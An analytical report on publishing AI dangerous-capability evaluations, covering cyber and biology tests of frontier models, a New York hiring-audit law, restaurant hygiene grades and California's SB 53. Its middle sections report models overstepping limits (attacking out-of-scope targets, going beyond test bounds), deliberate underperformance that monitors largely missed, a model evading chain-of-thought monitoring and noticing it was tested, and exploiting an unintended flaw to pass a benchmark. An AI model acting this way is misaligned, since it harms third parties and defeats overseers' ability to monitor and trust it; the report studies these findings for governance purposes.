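Models with downloadable weights are the easiest to test without the developer's cooperation, but also the hardest to restrict. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic took both offline and brought Fable back on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. No one could take GLM-5.2 offline this way. If Z.ai withdrew the weights, copies would remain online, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains of open models in general. So CAISI can show that the model helps people write exploits, but Z.ai can fix only later versions and its own service.

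Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models undermines limits on closed ones. If the UK's estimate is right, restricting a closed model's cyber skills gives defenders perhaps four to seven months, which helps if they use the time to repair software.

Governments can still restrict future releases and lawful use. The White House prefers bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A ban would bind law-abiding companies but not an attacker who already has a copy. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China proposed export controls in October 2026 on models that meet thresholds including two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.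 The leaderboard rule would give a developer that wants to export its model a reason to score badly.

Defenders of open weights reply that outside researchers find flaws and build safeguards. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others made this argument in a July letter to US policymakers, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Many signatories also make money from open models.

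Researchers can get much of the same access without a public release. A developer can give vetted outsiders a fixed version of the model with the safeguards off, let them record the values it computes internally, and let them retrain a copy on the developer's servers. CAISI's tests of American models show that part of this already works, and government institutes also test some models before release under agreements with developers. Vetted access would be enough for most of the tests described here, and the developer could still withdraw a dangerous model.

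But the developer usually decides who gets this access and for how long, and its contract may restrict what testers publish. Private test questions also have to pass through the developer's servers, whereas CAISI could run PortBench on V4 Pro without showing DeepSeek any of the tasks. A critic who doubts the results needs the developer's permission to repeat the tests. A law could let a public body choose the researchers and guarantee their right to publish. The researchers would still need a way to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers use.

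## Dangerous capabilities tested in private before release

Government institutes already get vetted access to some closed models. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release at the time. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. Both models are good at breaking into computer systems, so the developers and AISI had to decide how much they could publish without helping attackers.

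### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a cybersecurity project called Glasswing on 7 April. The company claimed that the model was too powerful for general release, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Most outsiders could not test this claim, but the AI Security Institute published an independent check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

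In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI calculated this rate by averaging five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and was still improving when the budget ran out. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

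The test conditions favoured the model. The testers told it to attack and gave it access to a network with no active defenders, and it was not penalised for triggering alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on the company network could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

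Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 2 of 10 attempts. It scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73 per cent, perhaps on a different selection of tasks. These differences are too small to establish which model is more dangerous.

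Publication gave defenders something to act on. AISI used the results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. Drew Breunig, cited in Willison (2026), noticed that the model did better the more tokens AISI spent, and inferred that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. This is a bold inference because the test network had no defenders, but he could not have made it if AISI had published only the scores. Anthropic had restricted the model before AISI published anything, so publication did not cause the restriction.

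### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI published the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

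| Test | Tester | Result | Left out of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser component | OpenAI | 100% | Little, since the benchmark is public |
| Attack on a browser | OpenAI | Success after 29 hours on a version lacking some protections, and after 12 more on the standard one | Product, configuration and workings of the attack |
| Attack on an operating system | OpenAI | Success within 12 hours | Product, configuration and workings of the attack |
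| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | OpenAI | 10 solved, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Names of the software |
| FrontierCyber, 226 tasks | Irregular | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Names of the products |

OpenAI distrusts the perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used another published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

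Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, reported successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor Sol solved any task in Irregular's hardest category. OpenAI's definition requires "many" hardened systems, while the card describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. This evidence shows that Astra can break some well-protected software, but not whether that amounts to "many" systems. OpenAI's verdict is still believable because it obliged the company to add expensive safeguards, although reporting a frightening capability is also good advertising for the model.

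The card's summary of AISI's work is mostly about how Astra behaves. AISI gave it difficult cyber tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and everything on it. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. According to TNW, AISI itself reported on 28 September that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The rate evidently depends on the set-up, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run.

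Simulation also kept the test safe. In 10 of 122 runs with other models, the AI Security Institute found agents going beyond what the test allowed. There were 19 such cases, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else gets a version with stricter safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards. So private findings can lead a company to delay a model before anyone publishes them, which is evidence against reading (a), that no governance works without publication. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI's own managers made the decision and the test results were not the only pressure on them. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

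### What an attacker gains at each level of detail

The security objection is hard to assess if publication is treated as all or nothing. A developer can separately publish the fact that a model reached a threshold, its score, the list of tasks, the testers' method or a working attack. Publication favours defenders when attackers learn little new from it, and when defenders can use it to fix a weakness before attackers exploit it.

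Disclosing only that a model has reached a capability threshold clearly helps defenders more than criminals. It gives criminals a reason to steal the model or get around its safeguards, but doesn't tell them how. It also shows companies that they need to install updates faster and legislators that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

They probably also gain more from scores. In one set of Irregular's tests, Astra averaged a 100 per cent success rate at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent at evasion. An attacker learns from this which jobs to give the model, and a defender learns that detecting intruders is still worth the money.

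Whether publishing a benchmark's task list helps attackers depends on whether the flaws in it are already public. ExploitBench uses public flaws, so attackers can learn little from its tasks, and the main reason to keep such tasks secret is contamination. In Sandbox Bench, however, all but one of the flaws were unknown before OpenAI's tests, and attackers could learn where to look from the names of the programs alone.

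OpenAI disclosed that Astra attacked the browser and operating system using OpenAI's standard coding software, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Anyone with full access to the model could copy this setup, whether a criminal or a company checking its own software. Restricted release gives defenders a head start of perhaps a few months. A method for getting past a model's refusals is different because it helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness.

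A working attack favours attackers until most users have installed the repair. OpenAI was clearly right to report the flaws to the software's makers and withhold the details from the public. Once the repairs are in place, publishing the attack would let outsiders check whether Astra did what OpenAI claims.

While software flaws remain unpatched, disclosure starts to help attackers more than defenders once it includes the task list. After the flaws are fixed, even the attack itself can be published fairly safely.

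### Lessons from computer security and their limits

Computer security researchers have long argued against "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the opposing view to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. They concede that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence because it creates false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the faults.

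They don't want everyone to publish everything at once, and they support the usual practice of telling the maker first. They also describe how companies such as AOL and Netflix released supposedly anonymous user data, which researchers then traced back to individuals. These demonstrations made organisations more careful. But the example also supports the security objection, because nobody could take back the released data.

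OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that good safeguards should still work after their details are published. Astra's probably wouldn't work as well, since the model itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and let about one in twelve through. OpenAI has further layers of protection, and secrecy is reasonable as one more, but the public can't tell how much the other layers depend on secrecy.

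Hall and colleagues also explain where the comparison with software fails. Publishing the measures that developers train AI systems on makes those measures easier to game, a problem for which Hall and colleagues see no good parallel in security. An AI system is also harder to separate from its training data, which may contain private or copyrighted material, so disclosure can harm people who had no part in building the system.

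The difference is bigger for dangerous capabilities. Kerckhoffs was in effect writing about locks, which can be improved once someone finds a flaw, but instructions for making a pathogen contain no flaw to repair. Vaccines and treatments also take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. In biology, the balance therefore shifts towards attackers earlier, and it may never shift back.

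### A verdict on biology that readers can't check

Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. To check a conclusion like this, a reader needs to know the tasks, how the model performed without its trained refusals, and what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Repeating the tests would also require access to the model.

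OpenAI's card for Astra gives some of this information. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it could help an expert develop a new threat, or could do the whole job without people. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, and it scored below the cut-off on all four tests.

| What Astra had to predict | Best score | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
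| Packaging of a virus used to deliver genes | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Readers can see that Astra reached none of the cut-offs, but they can't tell whether they are set at the right level. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary and admits that three were difficult to set. It based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra would have reached a cut-off of 0.5 on the first test. None of the experiments is a weapons task, so readers also have to trust OpenAI's judgement that they measure the right skills.

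Publishing the data would let models train on it and might reveal something dangerous. A confidential check would avoid both problems. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to a version of Astra without the usual refusals, but the results in the card come from SecureBio's own tests, not from these four.

Outsiders who see only the score would also miss faults in a test. OpenAI retired an older test after reading what its models had done. A label in the test software had revealed to some early versions that each problem had exactly one right answer.

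More detail allows readers to disagree with a verdict. Astra scored 63 per cent on a 60-question test for the lower "High" threshold, which concerns help for novices. The cut-off was 80 per cent. OpenAI cautiously counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 per cent. Readers know about this choice because OpenAI published both figures.

It is harder to show that a model has not crossed a threshold than to show that it has, because a poor score may only mean that the testers used the wrong method or the model held back. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably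 could not reliably catch a model that tried this in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the result is no evidence that it held back in the biology tests, but the verdict on biology assumes that it did not.

### When evaluators can't judge what they see

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues more generally against relying on disclosure, because disclosure restores oversight only if the overseer can judge what it receives. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from rules for software that advises on criminal sentences to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing software is a simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so disclosure would let a court assess it. Rost is most pessimistic about two other situations, one where the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, and one where the company sets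 the standard, runs the test and interprets the result itself.

The evidence for this is thin, as Rost largely admits. One person rated six cases on six criteria. The most capable models also had the weakest institutions overseeing them, so it is unclear whether capability or weak institutions caused the failures. The US medical device regulator had the fewest problems, although it deals with more complex technology than the sentencing courts do.

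Astra is a better test of the argument. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. In one experiment, OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as without certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra managed this in 60.9 per cent of cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. In AISI's version of the test, the figures were 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

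Astra also depends less on written reasoning than Sol does. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The estimate for Sol was under 4 minutes, though contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. When OpenAI ordered Astra to carry out an attack and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote less, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

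These results support part of Rost's argument. An evaluator could receive all of Astra's reasoning and still miss what mattered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore thought Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

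But an evaluator can see that a model has broken into a server without following its reasoning. In the same attack experiment, a monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. The gap in ability between model and evaluator therefore matters less for proving that a model can do something than for ruling it out or judging the model's motives. The gap also matters more in biology. On one of SecureBio's tests, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks, but expert reviewers were unsure whether it would work in practice.

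Some of the evaluators' problems were also much more ordinary than Rost's theory suggests. Apollo had three days for its tests. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare how often the two models mentioned being tested. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries AISI should have received were missing. OpenAI could solve most of these problems by giving evaluators more time and access, which is also the argument for permanent outside evaluators. Rost writes that a highly capable system hidden only by company secrecy would count against the theory. Astra is a mixed case, but disclosure could still help a good deal before it reached the limits Rost describes.

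More disclosure would not solve the other problem Rost raises, which is that the company judges itself. OpenAI released Astra after deciding that the model's better behaviour in tests outweighed the loss of monitorability. It promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not state the limit, so outsiders can't use the card to tell whether the next model has passed it.

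## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and its missing disclosures

OpenAI chose the standards for Astra, ran most of the tests and decided what to publish. New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers less choice, at least on paper. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post the results on its website and notify applicants. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

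### What the audit measures

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects and compares it with the group that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US employment lawyers use, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, but may face a lawsuit under other laws.

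Ratios for small groups are unreliable. If the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50 per cent, a tool that selects four of ten Native American applicants gives them a ratio of 0.8, while one that selects three gives them a ratio of 0.6. The city therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. The audits that Wright and colleagues read omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

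The audit required by Local Law 144 covers only race and sex, so it could easily miss age discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* recounts that in 2023 a tutoring company settled a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

Two audits can also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude data from certain periods if it discloses the exclusion. Most employers rent their tools, so usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how its software works.

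### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find published audit results from only five companies two months after enforcement began. That autumn, Wright and colleagues ran a wider search, in which 155 students looked for audits and notices as if they were job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The search found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

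Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, which means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test, so two companies can use the same software and only one of them may have to audit it.

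Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The lack of a published audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law, because outsiders don't know whether the law required one. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have decided that the law does not apply, or done the audit and hidden a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

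Employers may have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditing firms had clients that paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

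Hiding a bad audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and the audit contains the figures a plaintiff would want. The law offers no protection to employers who publish. Disclosure is therefore riskiest for employers with the worst tools, whose audits applicants most need to see.

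The audits that were published did little to help applicants. The students often failed to find a notice or an audit within half an hour, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers also don't have to report how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant who asks for a human reviewer may end up worse off.

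### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies on complaints to enforce the law, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to file one. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* shows that it received 2,494 complaints under its worker protection laws in 2025 alone.

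In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible violations the department had missed. The auditors also made 12 test calls about the law, and staff directed only three correctly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most when employers had disclosed nothing.

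The 17 cases are only possible violations, since the auditors also had to work with the law's vague scope. But they found far more of them than the city did while reviewing the same number of companies, which suggests the department could have done much better without any change in the law.

The department has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Firms that advise employers predict stricter enforcement in 2026, though such warnings also help them find clients. So far the main result is the department's promise, which it made because auditors had examined its work and which had little to do with the documents employers had published.

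### What restaurant grades did in Los Angeles

Researchers have studied disclosure in other fields for much longer. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil wrote an influential book on it, *Full Disclosure* (2007). Disclosure rules are meant to give customers information that changes what they choose, so that companies improve to win them back. In her later essay on AI, Graham warns that customers may have no real choice or no time to use the information, and that companies may be unable or unwilling to respond.

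According to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, the book's model of good disclosure was the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County display. The grade is simple, and customers see it when deciding where to eat.

The county had inspected restaurants for years. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their results. From January 1998 inspectors issued a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

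Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Where display became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C. Average scores rose by 5.3 per cent, and Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

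The hospital figure is important because inspectors might have started to give higher scores for the same kitchens. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene had really improved. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before).

This method works only if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the trend in the rest of the state. Ho and colleagues collected more years of data and found that it probably would not have. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. As the outbreak faded, illness fell faster there than elsewhere, which looked like an effect of the grades. The same method produced nearly identical "effects" in other Southern California counties that had not changed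 their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) conceded that the decline was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputed this explanation, which is hard to believe because the grades would have had to work about as well in counties that did not use them.

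Without the hospital result, lenient inspectors could again explain part of the rise in scores. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, which remain good evidence that customers cared. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that after the city later introduced its own grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. But this estimate also depends on the city and the rest of the state having had similar trends beforehand.

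The revenue result bears on reading (c), that other arrangements can replace publication. Los Angeles inspectors knew the scores before 1998, but a clean restaurant earned nothing extra until its customers knew them too, so telling only the regulator would not have produced this incentive. However, the county kept inspecting and could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. Publication therefore added to enforcement in Los Angeles, whereas New York's hiring law relies mainly on publication.

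### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that rules of this kind usually fail. They looked at laws on loans, medical consent, contracts and much else, and concluded from others' studies that such disclosures rarely improve decisions. Ben-Shahar (2014) went further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, his summary of their later book, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

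Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main explanation is that too many things have to go right. Legislators must pick the right facts, companies must collect them and report them honestly, and readers must find, understand and use them. If each of these six steps independently succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all six succeed only 26 per cent of the time. They also think that disclosure rules crowd out better ones, because a legislature that has required a notice can claim to have dealt with the problem.

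The argument covers only standard information that a law makes companies give to people facing unfamiliar decisions. This describes a job applicant reading a table of impact ratios well, but not an engineer reading a system card, so the argument is much weaker against disclosures meant for specialists.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, accepts many of the individual failures but not the general conclusion. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, he cites energy labels, greenhouse gas reporting and company accounts as disclosures that seem to work. He also cites tax returns and large financial institutions' reports to the Federal Reserve, but these are confidential, so they do little to support the case for publication. Company accounts are a better example because accountants certify them, and investors can sell their shares or sue.

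### Four conditions for a disclosure to work

The evidence suggests that a disclosure needs a clear duty to publish it, a format that allows comparison, a reader who can act on it and someone who checks it.

| Condition | Hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duty | Inspectors grade every restaurant, and most cities soon made display compulsory | Employers decide whether the law covers their tools |
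| Comparable format | One letter in the window | Tables in separate documents, often hard to find |
| Reader who can act | Customers can eat elsewhere | Applicants may need the job and know nothing about the alternative |
| Someone who checks | County inspectors | An auditor whom the employer pays, and a city department that waits for complaints |

Restaurant hygiene grades provide some direct evidence that a clear duty to disclose matters. Maricopa County in Arizona made its grades voluntary, and restaurants agreed to post them after only 58 per cent of inspections, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016). In the parts of Los Angeles County where display was voluntary, scores still rose by 3.9 per cent, but restaurants there may have expected display to become mandatory.

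Where people see the information also matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) tested what happened when the review website Yelp showed hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants. Signs that users intended to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. Putting the impact ratio beside the salary in a job advertisement would reach more applicants than publishing it on another page, though they would still need to know what the number meant.

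Someone other than a job applicant can act on a disclosure meant to protect applicants. The EEOC could investigate a ratio of 0.6 even if no applicant ever saw it, but it would normally come across the figure only after a complaint. The city has no central collection of audits that the EEOC or anyone else could search.

### Bad drafting or a bad idea

Defenders of disclosure can reply that Local Law 144 failed because the city wrote and enforced it badly. Wright and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the law's design and suggest several changes. The law could cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Employers could file audits in one format in a common repository. The city could also set a minimum impact ratio, and some form of legal protection could make it safer for employers to publish their audits.

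The first fix would eliminate most null compliance. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, already avoids much of the problem because it uses training compute and revenue to define which companies it covers.

Wright and colleagues also see some benefit in the law as it stands, because it makes employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. The duty to audit and publish was apparently enough to make the company drop the tools there, even though nobody outside the company had learned anything about them.

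Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably answer that the bad drafting has political causes. They argue that legislators choose disclosure because it is politically easy, and that companies then have every reason to resist or weaken the duty. Orts agrees that such rules are often a political compromise. A well-drafted law might succeed, but its supporters would have to overcome resistance from the same employers.

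The defenders are right that employers published too few audits for the law to be a fair test of reading (d), that publication is enough by itself. A better-drafted law would help researchers and plaintiffs a good deal, because they could find and compare the audits. It would do less for an applicant who needs the job whatever the ratio is. A minimum ratio would protect her even if she never read an audit, and the city could enforce it using audits that employers filed confidentially.

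## California's frontier AI law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

New York City's hiring law lets each employer decide whether it has anything to publish. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the largest AI developers much less discretion. Each must publish a safety framework, and violating its own framework is illegal. About a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required.

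SB 53 is a smaller successor to SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do, which led to the working group that wrote the California Report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described SB 53 as the first state law designed for potentially catastrophic AI risks.

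Legislators also scaled back the new bill to satisfy its opponents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

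### Which companies and risks the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The total includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A developer is "large", and has further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

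Outsiders can't easily apply the compute threshold, because the companies that use the most compute tend to disclose the least about it. This could matter for a smaller developer close to the limit, but it doesn't for OpenAI, which has said that it complies with SB 53. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

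SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover a model that rejects job applicants because of their age, however many people it affects.

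### What the public gets and what only the state gets

| Information | Which developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Everyone |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | All covered | Everyone |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | Everyone |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Office of Emergency Services |
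| Critical safety incidents | All covered | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |

SB 53 lets developers put the required information about a new model in a system card. Most large developers already published both system cards and frameworks, so the law mainly stops them from abandoning the practice. It requires less than the fullest system cards contain. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to publish the tests, or say how long the evaluators had or what their contracts barred them from saying.

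A developer must publish a report on a model once it makes the model available for others to use, so the public gets no report on models a company keeps for its own work. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The agency must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to know. The summaries give California some information about internal deployment, which outsiders see least, but that information depends on what the company decided to assess and how it summarised the results.

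The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports. The legislature argued that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The agency may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting in 2027, it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

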